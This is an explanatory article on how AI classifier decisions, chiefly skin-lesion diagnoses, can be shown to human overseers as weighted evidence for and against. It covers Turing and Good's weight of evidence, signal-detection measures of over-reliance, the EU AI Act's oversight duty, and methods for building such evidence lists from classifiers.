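# Presenting AI decisions to human overseers as evidence for and against

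## What an AI overseer sees, and how catching errors is measured

Human oversight of AI means having people watch an AI system's decisions and step in when one looks wrong. Some of that work happens over weeks, when engineers look for slow drift in a system's performance. Much of it happens case by case. The overseer is the person who reviews a loan application, a job candidate or a medical scan together with the system's decision, and must accept the decision, reject it or replace it.

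Designers often add an explanation to an AI's decision. Two common forms are a heat map of the parts of the input that affected the decision, and a list of the evidence for and against the decision that shows how strong each item is. The list seems better for catching mistakes, since a wrong decision will often have some evidence against it, though people can misread or ignore the list. Comparing the two also requires a careful definition of "better at catching mistakes".

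### One skin lesion, three displays

A clinician photographs a dark patch on a patient's back. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, labels the patch a melanocytic naevus, an ordinary mole. The clinician can accept the label and send the patient home, or reject it and order a biopsy. Suppose the label is wrong and the patch is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

The simplest display shows just a recommendation, such as the word "mole", perhaps with a probability. The clinician can judge it only against their own reading of the image and their general sense of how often the classifier errs.

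An unsigned saliency map colours the photograph to show how strongly each part affected the decision, but not in which direction. If the lower left edge of the patch is red, the clinician learns that the decision depended heavily on that edge. The map would look the same whether the edge pushed the classifier towards "mole" or pushed it the other way and was outweighed by the rest of the image.

A signed list of evidence might look like this:

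| Feature in the image | Bearing on "mole" | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network | for | strong |
| Regular pigmentation | for | substantial |
| Irregular streaks | against | substantial |
| Irregular dots and globules | neither | not significant |

The entries are invented, but the features are real. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a tool that looks for twelve such features in skin images and reports how strongly each one supports or undermines a diagnosis. The strength words come from Alvarez Melis and colleagues' seven-step scale, which runs from "decisive against" to "decisive in favour". Each word is based on a number called the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the feature is if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong.

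The list gives the clinician specific evidence to check, which a bare label does not. They can look for the streaks, and if the streaks are plainly there and worse than "substantial" suggests, they have a reason to reject the label. They can also disregard an item. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, give the example of dense hair over a lesion. The model may give the hair a large weight, and a clinician who knows that hair is irrelevant should treat that weight as zero.

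An item on the list can also be wrong before anyone weighs it, because someone has to teach the system what a feature such as an irregular streak looks like, and the system can learn it incorrectly. *SketchXplain* (2026) explains skin diagnoses through four signs (asymmetry, ragged border, varied colour, and a diameter above 6 mm), but its images weren't labelled for these signs, so its developers estimated them with simple image-processing rules. A heat map can help by showing which part of the image the system identified as the feature. The prototype in *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) uses both a heat map to locate each piece of evidence and a list to show which diagnoses it supports or contradicts. The user can correct the evidence and watch the diagnoses change.

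A designer must also decide whether to show the system's answer at all. In recommendation-driven support, the system states its answer and then explains it. In hypothesis-driven support, it gives evidence for and against each possible answer and may withhold its own. The skin tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* is hypothesis-driven. The user picks one of seven diagnoses, sees the evidence for and against it, then tries another. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, calls this approach evaluative AI. It suits a clinician who is still deciding better than an overseer who has a finished decision to approve, though a designer could show that overseer the same evidence. Le and colleagues measured the skin classifier's accuracy on 140 test images but did not test whether anyone diagnoses better with the tool.

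### Signed and contrastive explanations

Discussions of evidence "for and against" tend to conflate two properties of explanations. An explanation is signed if it shows whether each feature counts for or against the decision. It is contrastive if it shows why the system gave this answer rather than a named alternative.

The list for the mole diagnosis marks evidence as for or against but doesn't name an alternative, so "against" means against a mole compared with the six other diagnoses combined. The explanation "mole rather than melanoma, because the pigment network looks typical" names an alternative, but it doesn't give the strength of the evidence and leaves out any evidence for melanoma.

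Whether a feature counts for or against a diagnosis can depend on the alternative it is compared with. In a made-up example, seven diagnoses are equally common, and irregular dots appear in 40% of moles, 60% of melanomas and 5% of each of the other five. The dots then appear in about 14% of cases that are not moles. Because they are nearly three times as common in moles, a signed list for "mole" would put them in the "for" column. Compared with melanoma alone, they count against a mole, because they are one and a half times as common in melanomas. A clinician who is mainly worried about melanoma needs that comparison, and the mole list doesn't show it. Opening the melanoma list as well would help, because it would show the dots as stronger evidence for melanoma than the mole list shows them to be for a mole. They are about five and a half times as common in melanomas as in the other six diagnoses.

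### Why over-reliance alone misleads

Researchers who study how people use AI decisions usually measure two kinds of failure: over-reliance, the share of wrong AI decisions that the person agrees with, and under-reliance, the share of correct AI decisions that the person disagrees with. For an overseer, over-reliance seems to be the more important measure, because it shows how many of the AI's mistakes got through.

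Suppose two overseers, Ana and Ben, review the same 100 decisions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. This error rate is roughly that of the skin classifiers in *Visual Evaluative AI*, which mostly scored between 73 and 81 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. Ana rejects 10 of the wrong decisions and 8 of the correct ones. Ben rejects 15 of the wrong ones and 30 of the correct ones.

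| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions rejected, of 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Correct decisions rejected, of 80 | 8 | 30 |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 25% |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 37.5% |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 37.5 points |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.28 | 0.99 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.64 | −0.18 |

Ben does twice as well as Ana on over-reliance, but he also rejects more than a third of the classifier's correct answers. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting one means choosing the other, Ana gets 82 of 100 right and Ben gets 65, while the classifier alone would get 80.

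An overseer can even get a good over-reliance score without looking at a single image. Rejecting three in four decisions at random will, on average, match Ben's 25%, and rejecting every decision gives 0%, the best possible score.

Ana and Ben differ from the dice in discrimination, which is how much more often a person agrees with correct AI decisions than with wrong ones. Ana agrees with 90% of the correct decisions and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. Ben agrees with 62.5% and 25%, a gap of 37.5 points. The gap for the dice is zero. Ben would lead Ana if he had caught one more of the 20 wrong decisions, so this sample is too small to justify calling her the sharper overseer. The big difference between them is that Ben rejects decisions much more readily.

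Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with picking out faint signals from noise, gives each of these things its own number. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to oversight, with inaccurate and unfair outputs as the thing to detect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. Let $H$ be the share of wrong decisions that the overseer rejects and $FA$ the share of correct decisions that the overseer rejects. Then

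$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −1.28. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the overseer tells wrong decisions from correct ones. The criterion, $c$, measures the overseer's general readiness to reject and is low for people who reject readily. Some papers reverse this convention. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats taking the advice as the response of interest, so a negative criterion there marks a person who tends to accept. In experiments that show each person only a few errors, overseers often catch all the wrong decisions or none of them, which makes the formula give an infinite value. The usual fix is to add half a case to each count.

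If Ana lowered the bar for rejection enough to catch 15 wrong decisions, as Ben does, and kept the same sensitivity of 1.28, Ana would also reject about 22 correct ones, compared with Ben's 30.

Whether Ana's criterion is the right one depends on the stakes. If a missed melanoma is more than 4.4 times as bad as a needless rejection, Ben does less damage than Ana despite his false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the best threshold as the ratio of correct to wrong decisions, multiplied by the stakes of handling a correct decision properly and divided by the stakes of handling a wrong one properly. With 80 correct decisions to 20 wrong and equal stakes, an overseer should reject only when what they see is at least four times as probable for a wrong decision as for a correct one. If wrong decisions matter eight times as much, the threshold falls to one half.

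A list with an "against" column could reduce over-reliance in two ways. It could help people see which decisions are wrong, which would raise their discrimination. Or it could just make them uneasy about every decision, which would lower their bar for rejection without changing their discrimination. A memo telling staff to reject more decisions would also have this second effect.

### Agreement, reliance and confidence

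*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people rely on AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance, so at least five reported the first without the second. The paper also describes a subtler problem with both measures. If the clinician had already mistaken the patch for a mole before seeing the label, the AI did not cause their agreement with it; both made the same error independently. Twenty of the 22 experiments isolated the influence of the advice by asking people for their own answer first, then showing them the AI's answer and letting them revise. This differs from the job of most overseers, who see the AI's decision from the start.

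The problem is worse when the system withholds its answer, because people cannot rely on a recommendation they never saw. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le and colleagues dealt with this by counting how often people chose the answer the model would have given. Their formula for over-reliance is a little looser than their description, because it counts every case in which the person and the model are both wrong. With three possible answers, that includes people who rejected the model's wrong answer and then picked another wrong one, which for an overseer would mean catching the error but failing to correct it.

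All of these measures treat a decision as a yes or a no, so they don't record how sure the person was. The Brier score includes this by asking the person for a probability. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. A clinician who accepts the wrong label "mole" at 55% confidence scores $0.55^2$, or 0.30, while one who accepts it at 99% scores 0.98. Over-reliance would count the two errors equally, although the first clinician is far more likely to order a follow-up.

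The Brier score is also not enough on its own, because it is a good measure of the final judgment but a poor measure of what the overseer contributed to it. An overseer who approves all 100 of the classifier's decisions and says "80% sure" each time scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, without catching a single error.

### The legal duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. This category includes AI for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI inside regulated products. Under the amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable overseers to interpret the output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

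These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, was that technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of those standards, on quality management, had come out.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), warned that putting a human in the loop is unlikely by itself to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by some twenty oversight researchers including Miller, adds that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without real power to do so. It points out that overseers need the right cues on the screen, and must notice them and interpret them correctly.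 In the house-price experiment of *Towards the New XAI*, people who saw the model's answer were also wrong in about 74% of the cases that the model got wrong.

Article 14 does not specify how many wrong decisions an overseer must catch or how many correct ones they may reject.

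## How the weight of evidence for and against a hypothesis is calculated

Each word in the mole list stands for a weight of evidence, and these weights add up to a total for or against the diagnosis. Overlapping features can inflate the total, and comparing the diagnosis with several others lumped together can change whether an item counts for or against it.

### From odds to weights

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. If a patch has a 20% chance of being a melanoma and an 80% chance of being a mole, the odds of melanoma are 1 to 4, or 0.25.

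Counting cases is a simple way to see how evidence changes odds. Alan Turing (2015) did this with invented figures in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a secret wartime paper on codebreaking published decades after his death. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of these men die in bed, compared with a quarter of the men who die of other causes. So out of 60 men, 12 die of heart failure, 8 of them in bed, and 48 die of something else, 12 of them in bed. Before we know where a man died, the odds that heart failure killed him are 12 to 48, or one quarter. Once we learn that he died in bed, they are 8 to 12, or two thirds. The odds have been multiplied by 8/3, which is how many times more likely men who die of heart failure are to die in bed than men who die of other causes.

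The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis $h$, an alternative $h'$ and evidence $e$,

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(h)\,P(e \mid h)}{P(e)}, \qquad P(h' \mid e) = \frac{P(h')\,P(e \mid h')}{P(e)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(e)$, the overall probability of the evidence, and leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(h \mid e)}{P(h' \mid e)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(h)}{P(h')}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

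A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, taking logarithms of both sides turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + w_1 + w_2 + \dots$$

Each $w$ is a weight of evidence, the logarithm of one likelihood ratio. It is positive for evidence that supports the hypothesis, negative for evidence against it, and zero for evidence that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true.

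A display could instead show how many percentage points each feature added to the probability, but the same feature would then get a different score depending on where the probability started. A likelihood ratio of 8 raises a probability of 20% to 67%, but it raises 90% only to 99%. The British statistician I. J. Good objected to percentage points for a related reason in *Weight of Evidence* (1985). Going from 50% to 75% and going from 75% to 100% are both gains of 25 points, but the second ends in certainty, which no finite amount of evidence can produce. Good also showed that the weight must be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, in some choice of unit, if it is to depend only on the two probabilities of the evidence, determine the posterior odds when combined with the prior, and add up across pieces of evidence.

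### Turing, Good and the deciban

Turing used these sums at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, against the German navy's Enigma cipher machine. The navy chose three wheels from a set of eight, which gave 336 possible orders, too many for the codebreakers' search machines to try routinely. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes how the codebreakers reduced the search by using a statistical procedure called Banburismus to identify the right-hand wheel.

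The codebreakers wrote their weights on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, and Turing named the unit after the town. One ban is a likelihood ratio of 10, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban:

$$\text{weight in decibans} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid h')}$$

A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibans, 4 is about 6, 5 is about 7, 8 is about 9, 10 is 10, and 20 is about 13. If a hypothesis starts at even odds, 10 decibans of evidence raise its probability to 91%, 20 to 99%, and 30 to 99.9%.

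Good joined Turing's section in May 1941 and became his main statistical assistant. After the war he wrote a chapter on the subject in his book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). Banburismus was still secret, so he credited Turing with borrowing the decibel from acoustics but did not mention Banbury. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, noted that the American philosopher Charles Peirce had already used the name "weight of evidence" for the same logarithm in 1878.

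Good thought a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice, and expected the unit to improve the judgment of doctors and lawyers. The physicist E. T. Jaynes agreed about the smallest noticeable change in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft textbook chapter, and invited readers to check it by introspection. Both men were guessing from an analogy with loudness, where a decibel is about the smallest difference people can hear.

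### A worked case with three features

Suppose that one in five of the patches a clinic sees is a melanoma and the rest are ordinary moles. The system finds three features in a new image. The figures are invented:

- Irregular streaks appear in 40% of melanomas and 5% of moles, a ratio of 8.
- A typical pigment network appears in 15% of melanomas and 60% of moles, a ratio of 1/4.
- Irregular pigmentation appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of moles, a ratio of 3.

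The prior odds of melanoma are 1 to 4. If the features are independent, the posterior odds are

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 8 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 = 1.5$$

which is a probability of 60%. Along the way, the probability goes from 20% to 67%, down to 33%, and up to 60%. In decibans, with one block for each, the case looks like this:

| | Odds or ratio | Decibans | Against melanoma | For melanoma |
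|---|---|---|---:|:---|
| Prior odds | 1/4 | −6.0 | ██████ | |
| Irregular streaks | 8 | +9.0 | | █████████ |
| Typical pigment network | 1/4 | −6.0 | ██████ | |
| Irregular pigmentation | 3 | +4.8 | | █████ |
| **Posterior odds** | **1.5** | **+1.8** | | ██ |

The bars show that this is a close call. Removing either of the two items in favour would make melanoma less likely than not.

They also let the clinician correct the sum. If the clinician thinks the image is too blurred to tell whether the pigment network is typical, they can remove that bar, and the odds of melanoma rise to 6 to 1, or 86%. If they can see that there is no typical network, its absence is evidence for melanoma. A typical network is missing from 85% of melanomas and 40% of moles, so its absence has a ratio of about 2.1, and the odds become nearly 13 to 1, or 93%. A tool that lists only the features it found would leave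 out this evidence.

*Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Daumé and colleagues, 2019) shows such bars for a breast tumour that a real classifier labelled malignant, and the evidence is similarly mixed. The prior odds, radius and area each counted slightly against that label, but concavity and compactness counted strongly for it and outweighed them.

### Correct answers with evidence against them

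Correct decisions often have evidence against them, so a long bar on the "against" side does not by itself show that a decision is wrong. Good's 1985 survey gives the example of a loaded die that lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with this die as with a fair one, so each six adds 3 decibans to the hypothesis that the die is loaded. Any other number is slightly more probable with a fair die and subtracts 1 deciban. If the die is loaded, two throws in three will, on average, be evidence against the true hypothesis. The total still tends to rise over many throws, because each six adds more than two other throws subtract. Turing showed that the average weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative.

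The total weight of evidence can also mislead. When many small weights add up, the total roughly follows a bell curve. Turing found that its standard deviation, in decibans, is about three times the square root of its average, a result discussed in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003). If the evidence favours the truth by 16 decibans on average, a ratio of 40, the total will be less than 4 decibans, a ratio of 2.5, about one time in six. If the average is 4 decibans, the total will favour the wrong hypothesis about one time in four.

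An overseer who rejected every decision with a noticeable piece of evidence against it would reject many correct ones, so the overseer has to weigh that piece against the rest of the evidence.

### Features that repeat each other

Simply adding the weights assumes that the features are independent under each hypothesis. Among melanomas, seeing one feature must not make another more or less likely, and the same must hold among moles. Turing made this assumption about the letters of a coded message. He admitted that it was not quite correct, but considered it a useful approximation.

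Treating findings as independent is sometimes a very bad approximation. Suppose a system has one detector for "irregular streaks" and another for "radiating lines", and both pick up the same marks in the image. Each has a likelihood ratio of 10, so multiplying them gives 100. With prior odds of 1 to 10, the posterior odds are then 10 to 1, or 91%. But the two detections are one piece of evidence about the patch, with a ratio of 10, so the correct posterior odds are even, or 50%.

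To repair the sum, calculate the second ratio among cases that already have the first feature:

$$\frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid h)}{P(e_1, e_2 \mid h')} = \frac{P(e_1 \mid h)}{P(e_1 \mid h')} \times \frac{P(e_2 \mid e_1, h)}{P(e_2 \mid e_1, h')}$$

If the lines always appear when the streaks do, both probabilities in the last fraction are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the second detector adds 0 decibans. Most overlaps are partial. For example, if the lines appear in 90% of melanomas with streaks and 60% of moles with streaks, the second detector contributes a ratio of 1.5, and the posterior probability is 60%.

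Dependence can also make the plain sum too small. For example, two signs might each appear in half of melanomas and half of moles. Each sign alone adds 0 decibans, so the plain sum is 0. But if they appear together in 40% of melanomas and only 10% of moles, a patch with both has a likelihood ratio of 4, or 6 decibans.

The conditional formula gives the right total, but each feature's bar depends on the order of the features. Of the two duplicate detectors, the first gets 10 decibans and the second gets none. An overseer who saw a zero next to "radiating lines" could easily conclude that the lines don't matter, when they got a zero only because the streaks came first.

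Prior odds can also lead to double counting. Good warned jurors not to treat being on trial as a sign of guilt before hearing the evidence, because the evidence in court overlaps with the reasons for the trial. Similarly, if family doctors refer patients to a skin clinic because of irregular streaks, the clinic's high rate of melanoma already partly reflects those streaks. Adding the full weight of the streaks to prior odds based on that rate would count them twice.

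### Alternatives that mix several possibilities

A likelihood ratio needs the probability of the evidence under the alternative. If the alternative is "anything other than $h$", that probability is an average over everything it includes. With two other possibilities, $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(e \mid h)}{v_1 P(e \mid h_1) + v_2 P(e \mid h_2)}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the probabilities of $h_1$ and $h_2$ if $h$ is false, before anyone looks at the evidence.

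Say the evidence has a probability of 0.3 under $h$, 0.1 under $h_1$ and 0.6 under $h_2$:

| How probable $h_1$ and $h_2$ are | Probability of the evidence if $h$ is false | Likelihood ratio | The evidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally probable | 0.35 | 0.86 | against $h$ |
| $h_1$ nine times as probable as $h_2$ | 0.15 | 2 | for $h$ |

The evidence and the three hypotheses are the same in each row. The sign changes because the rows differ in how probable $h_1$ is relative to $h_2$. The change happens where $h_1$ is one and a half times as probable as $h_2$.

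Likelihood ratios therefore don't separate the evidence from prior beliefs as neatly as the formula for two hypotheses suggests. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) makes this point with a general version of the formula that allows any number of possibilities on each side. The priors within a side drop out only if every possibility on that side gives the evidence the same probability. The irregular dots in the earlier example counted as evidence for a mole because melanoma was one of six equally common alternatives. In a clinic where melanomas made up more than about 64% of the patches that weren't moles, the same dots would count against a mole. A tool used there with its old weights would wrongly list them as evidence for one.

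Mixed alternatives also bring back the problem of dependence, even when the features are independent within each diagnosis. Suppose a second feature has the same three probabilities as the feature in the first row of the table. The first feature has already made $h_2$ six times as probable as $h_1$, so the second is more likely than the first was to appear if $h$ is false. Its ratio is therefore 0.57 instead of 0.86.

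Comparing hypotheses two at a time avoids both difficulties. The ratio for "mole against melanoma" stays the same whatever the mix of other diagnoses, as long as each diagnosis looks the same from one clinic to the next. Good compared this approach to a chess tournament in which everyone plays everyone. However, the overseer has more lists to read, because checking one of seven diagnoses takes six separate comparisons.

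Even then, the right answer might not be among the hypotheses. Turing imagined three coded messages that all had the letters VG in the same place. He guessed that the chance of a rule requiring this was one in five million. But three such matches would be so unlikely with random letters that the odds came out at about 60 to 1 in favour of a rule. He called this argument "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed only for a fixed rule or random letters. VG might, for example, have been a simple substitution for a common pair such as TH. Similarly, a large weight of evidence for melanoma over a mole is little help if the patch is really a tattoo.

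### What the weights leave out

A weight measures a change in the odds, so an overseer also needs the prior odds to work out how likely the decision is to be right. The three features in the worked case together multiply the odds of melanoma by 6. With prior odds of 1 to 4, that gives a probability of 60%. In a screening programme with prior odds of 1 to 100, the same features would give about 6%, although the list of evidence would still favour melanoma. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) argues for showing the prior separately, because people, including experts, often neglect it when they judge probabilities.

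The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised a puzzle about weight of evidence in the published discussion of Good's 1985 survey. In a version with two switches, each is on half the time, but both are on only 5% of the time. Learning that the first is on raises the probability that both are on from 5% to 10% and lowers the probability that the second is on from 50% to 10%. The same fact therefore supports one statement and counts against the other, even though the two are equivalent once the first switch is known to be on. Good replied that there is no contradiction, because the two statements started from different odds. The weight measures how far each statement's odds moved, and both ended at the same odds.

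The weights also leave out how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose that missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. A biopsy then makes sense whenever the odds of melanoma are higher than 1 to 20, or −13 decibans. The worked case is at +1.8 decibans, far above that threshold, so a biopsy is clearly justified even though melanoma is only slightly more likely than not.

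Finally, the total doesn't show how much evidence there was. In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes (1921) used the word "weight" for this amount. In his sense, new relevant evidence always adds weight, even if it lowers the probability of the conclusion or leaves it unchanged. One of his examples is drawing a ball from an urn. If you know that half the balls are white, the chance of drawing a white one is 50%. If you don't know the proportions, it may still be 50%, but you have much less evidence. Keynes was unsure how much this mattered in practice.

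Good called it a "crummy concept" compared with his own, but suggested measuring it by adding up the weights without their signs. By that measure, the three features in the worked case total 19.8 decibans, while their net weight is 7.8 decibans in favour of melanoma. A single feature with a ratio of 6 would give the same net weight and the same 60% probability, but with no conflicting evidence. An overseer might reasonably want to examine the three-feature case more closely.

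Good's measure depends on how the tool divides up the evidence. If the tool combined the streaks and the pigment network into one item called "structure", their 9 decibans for melanoma and 6 against would become a single bar of 3 decibans for it. The posterior probability would still be 60%, but the overseer would no longer see any feature that counted against melanoma.

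## How a classifier's decision is turned into a list of evidence

The worked case began with known figures, such as how often streaks appear in melanomas and in moles, but most classifiers don't compute figures like these. A skin classifier computes how probable each diagnosis is given a photograph, while a weight of evidence requires knowing how probable a feature is given the diagnosis. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a method for getting from the first kind of probability to the second that works with many kinds of classifier. Someone has to choose which features to group, which answers to compare and where the probabilities come from, and an overseer reading the finished list may see none of these choices.

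### Principles taken from human explanation

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues based the method on five principles from research on how people explain things to each other, including Miller's survey of more than 250 papers. An explanation should show why the answer was this one and not another, cover every alternative, come in simple parts, use quantities that people understand, and leave out minor facts. A doctor naturally does most of this when explaining that a fever rules out a cold, and that chills then favour pneumonia over bronchitis.

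Weights of evidence fit these principles fairly well, because each one compares two hypotheses and they can be added together. It is less certain that people find them easy to understand. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite laboratory research, some of it from 1885, suggesting that human confidence follows the logarithm of the odds, but they recommend testing this with the people who will use the explanations. They also acknowledge that their method assumes machine explanations should resemble human ones. This assumption matters to an overseer because an explanation can feel natural without making a wrong decision easier to spot.

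### Grouping features and ruling out answers in steps

A health record can contain thousands of entries, too many for people to read as separate bars. The method therefore lets the designer group features, such as related symptoms or neighbouring pixels, and gives each group one weight. It calculates each group's weight given the groups before it, so their order affects the bars, as it did for the duplicate detectors. Designers can order the groups based on what they know about the features, by weight, or at random.

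The method rules out alternative answers in steps, because comparing flu with thousands of other diseases at once is nearly useless. If a classifier has diagnosed flu, the method might first show the evidence for viral diseases against bacterial ones, then the evidence for flu against the other viral diseases. Each step has its own prior odds, bars and total.

When the answers have no natural division, an algorithm chooses one. At each step it looks for a group of answers that includes the classifier's choice and that the evidence strongly favours over the rest. It penalises groups much larger or smaller than half of the remaining answers, so seven diagnoses would take about three steps and a thousand about ten.

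The algorithm searches for divisions that make the classifier's choice look well supported, so it tends to discard weak alternatives early and keep serious rivals until the end. If the classifier has mistaken a melanoma for a mole, the first step might show overwhelming evidence for "mole or melanoma" against the other five diagnoses. The close comparison between mole and melanoma would appear only at the last step, so an overseer short of time should probably read that step first.

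### Estimating how common each feature is

Some classifiers already contain the probabilities the method needs. A naive Bayes classifier, for example, learns how common each feature is under each answer and multiplies the results as if the features were independent. For other classifiers, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model. They run the classifier on many inputs, group the inputs by the answer it gave, and estimate how the features are distributed within each group. They use the classifier's predictions rather than the true answers because they want to explain the classifier.

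The simplest version draws a bell curve for each feature in each pile. Suppose that the patches a classifier labels as melanomas have an average diameter of 8 mm, those it labels as moles average 5 mm, and both have a standard deviation of 2 mm. A new patch measures 7 mm. The weight, in natural logarithms, is

$$\frac{(7-5)^2 - (7-8)^2}{2 \times 2^2} = 0.375$$

which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of melanoma, or 1.6 decibans. The weight changes sign at 6.5 mm, halfway between the two averages.

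Bell curves can also produce silly results. If the standard deviation is 4 mm for melanomas and 1 mm for moles, a tiny patch of 2 mm becomes evidence *for* melanoma, with a ratio of about 7, because the curve for moles is so narrow that a 2 mm mole looks almost impossible. A clinician who saw "small diameter" in the "for" column would be right to ignore it, but might not realize that the curve was at fault rather than the classifier.

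The display then translates weights into the scale of words used in the mole list, which has three steps on each side (substantial, strong and decisive) and "not significant" in the middle. The words are easier to read than numbers, but the overseer can't add them together. Suppose the cut-offs were likelihood ratios of 3, 10 and 100. Ratios of 11 and 90 would then both be "strong". Four independent features with a ratio of 2 each would all be "not significant", although their combined ratio of 16 would be "strong". The method also lets designers hide items below a threshold to keep the list short, and then the overseer wouldn't see those four features.

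### How accurate and stable the weights are

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues checked the estimates against a classifier whose true weights they knew, a naive Bayes classifier trained on 1,000 made-up cases. They treated it as a black box and fitted a second model to its answers. The estimated weights got closer to the true ones as the researchers used more cases, and gradually further away as they added features.

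This is an easy test, as they point out, because the second model made the same independence assumption as the classifier. The result shows that a moderate amount of data is enough when the stand-in model suits the classifier. It doesn't show how large the error would be when a naive Bayes model stands in for a neural network, which is the case that matters most in practice.

They also tested whether a small change to the input causes a large change in the explanation. An overseer would have little reason to trust a list that changed a lot when someone retook the photograph. They compared the stability of their weights with that of two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, on standard datasets, and found theirs about as stable or more stable on all but one. The classifier was again naive Bayes, which suits their method particularly well.

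### What ten practitioners made of the explanations

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues then watched ten machine-learning practitioners use the tool. The classifier was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that used 59 features to sort news articles into six categories, such as "Business" and "Lifestyle". The practitioners had between 1 and 20 years of experience, but rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 out of 7. They did a tutorial of roughly 40 minutes, then answered questions about the classifier. Sessions took 1.7 hours on average.

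Prior probabilities caused the most trouble. Seven of the ten struggled with them, and the group spent a third of its tutorial time on them. Most ended up ignoring the priors or using them incorrectly. They could still answer the later questions for which priors mattered, perhaps because the tool also displayed the resulting probabilities. If so, designers who want overseers to account for priors might do better to show the final probability next to the bars than to explain prior odds.

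Some people also confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two of them gave wrong answers because of it. The mistake is easy to make because an article's negative sentiment score can count in favour of "Business", in which case its bar points to the positive side.

The step-by-step explanations did better. Seven of the ten participants correctly answered questions about why the classifier had ruled out certain categories, and one described the steps as a "story of how the prediction was made". Participants had no clear preference between single features and groups of features, and kept switching between the two. Some of the more experienced participants distrusted anything that looked automated, including the feature groups, though the researchers had made these by hand.

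These results concern only whether people can read the explanations. Participants answered questions about which aspects of an article contributed most to a prediction, or why the classifier had not chosen other categories. They did not have to decide whether to overrule the classifier, and there was no comparison group with a different display. The sample was also favourable, since the ten participants were data specialists who had a long tutorial. If most of them had trouble with priors, a loan officer with five minutes of training probably will too.

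### Finding features in images

Individual pixels make poor evidence, because "the pixel in row 212 is dark brown" means nothing to a clinician. In *Visual Evaluative AI*, Le and colleagues therefore had the system find larger visual features, which they call concepts, and weigh those as evidence.

Le and colleagues built two versions. One uses named concepts, such as "irregular streaks". The main collection of skin images had no labels for these, so they taught the system each concept with 50 images that showed it and 50 that didn't, all from a different collection. In the other version, an algorithm finds recurring patterns in the network's internal signals. Nobody has to label anything, but the patterns have no names. The user sees "Feature 3", a highlighted area of the image and five other images with the same pattern, and has to work out what the pattern is.

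Le and colleagues then replaced the network's final layer, which normally picks the diagnosis, with a weight-of-evidence model. The list therefore comes from the part of the system that makes the decision, but the result is a new classifier. With one network, it scored about as well as the original: 80.6 with eight unnamed patterns and 79.5 with the named concepts, compared with 80.3. With another, the named concepts lowered the score from 77.1 to 73.1. Even two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images can disagree on as many as 40% of them, so a hospital that already uses the original network couldn't use the new model's list to explain the original's decisions.

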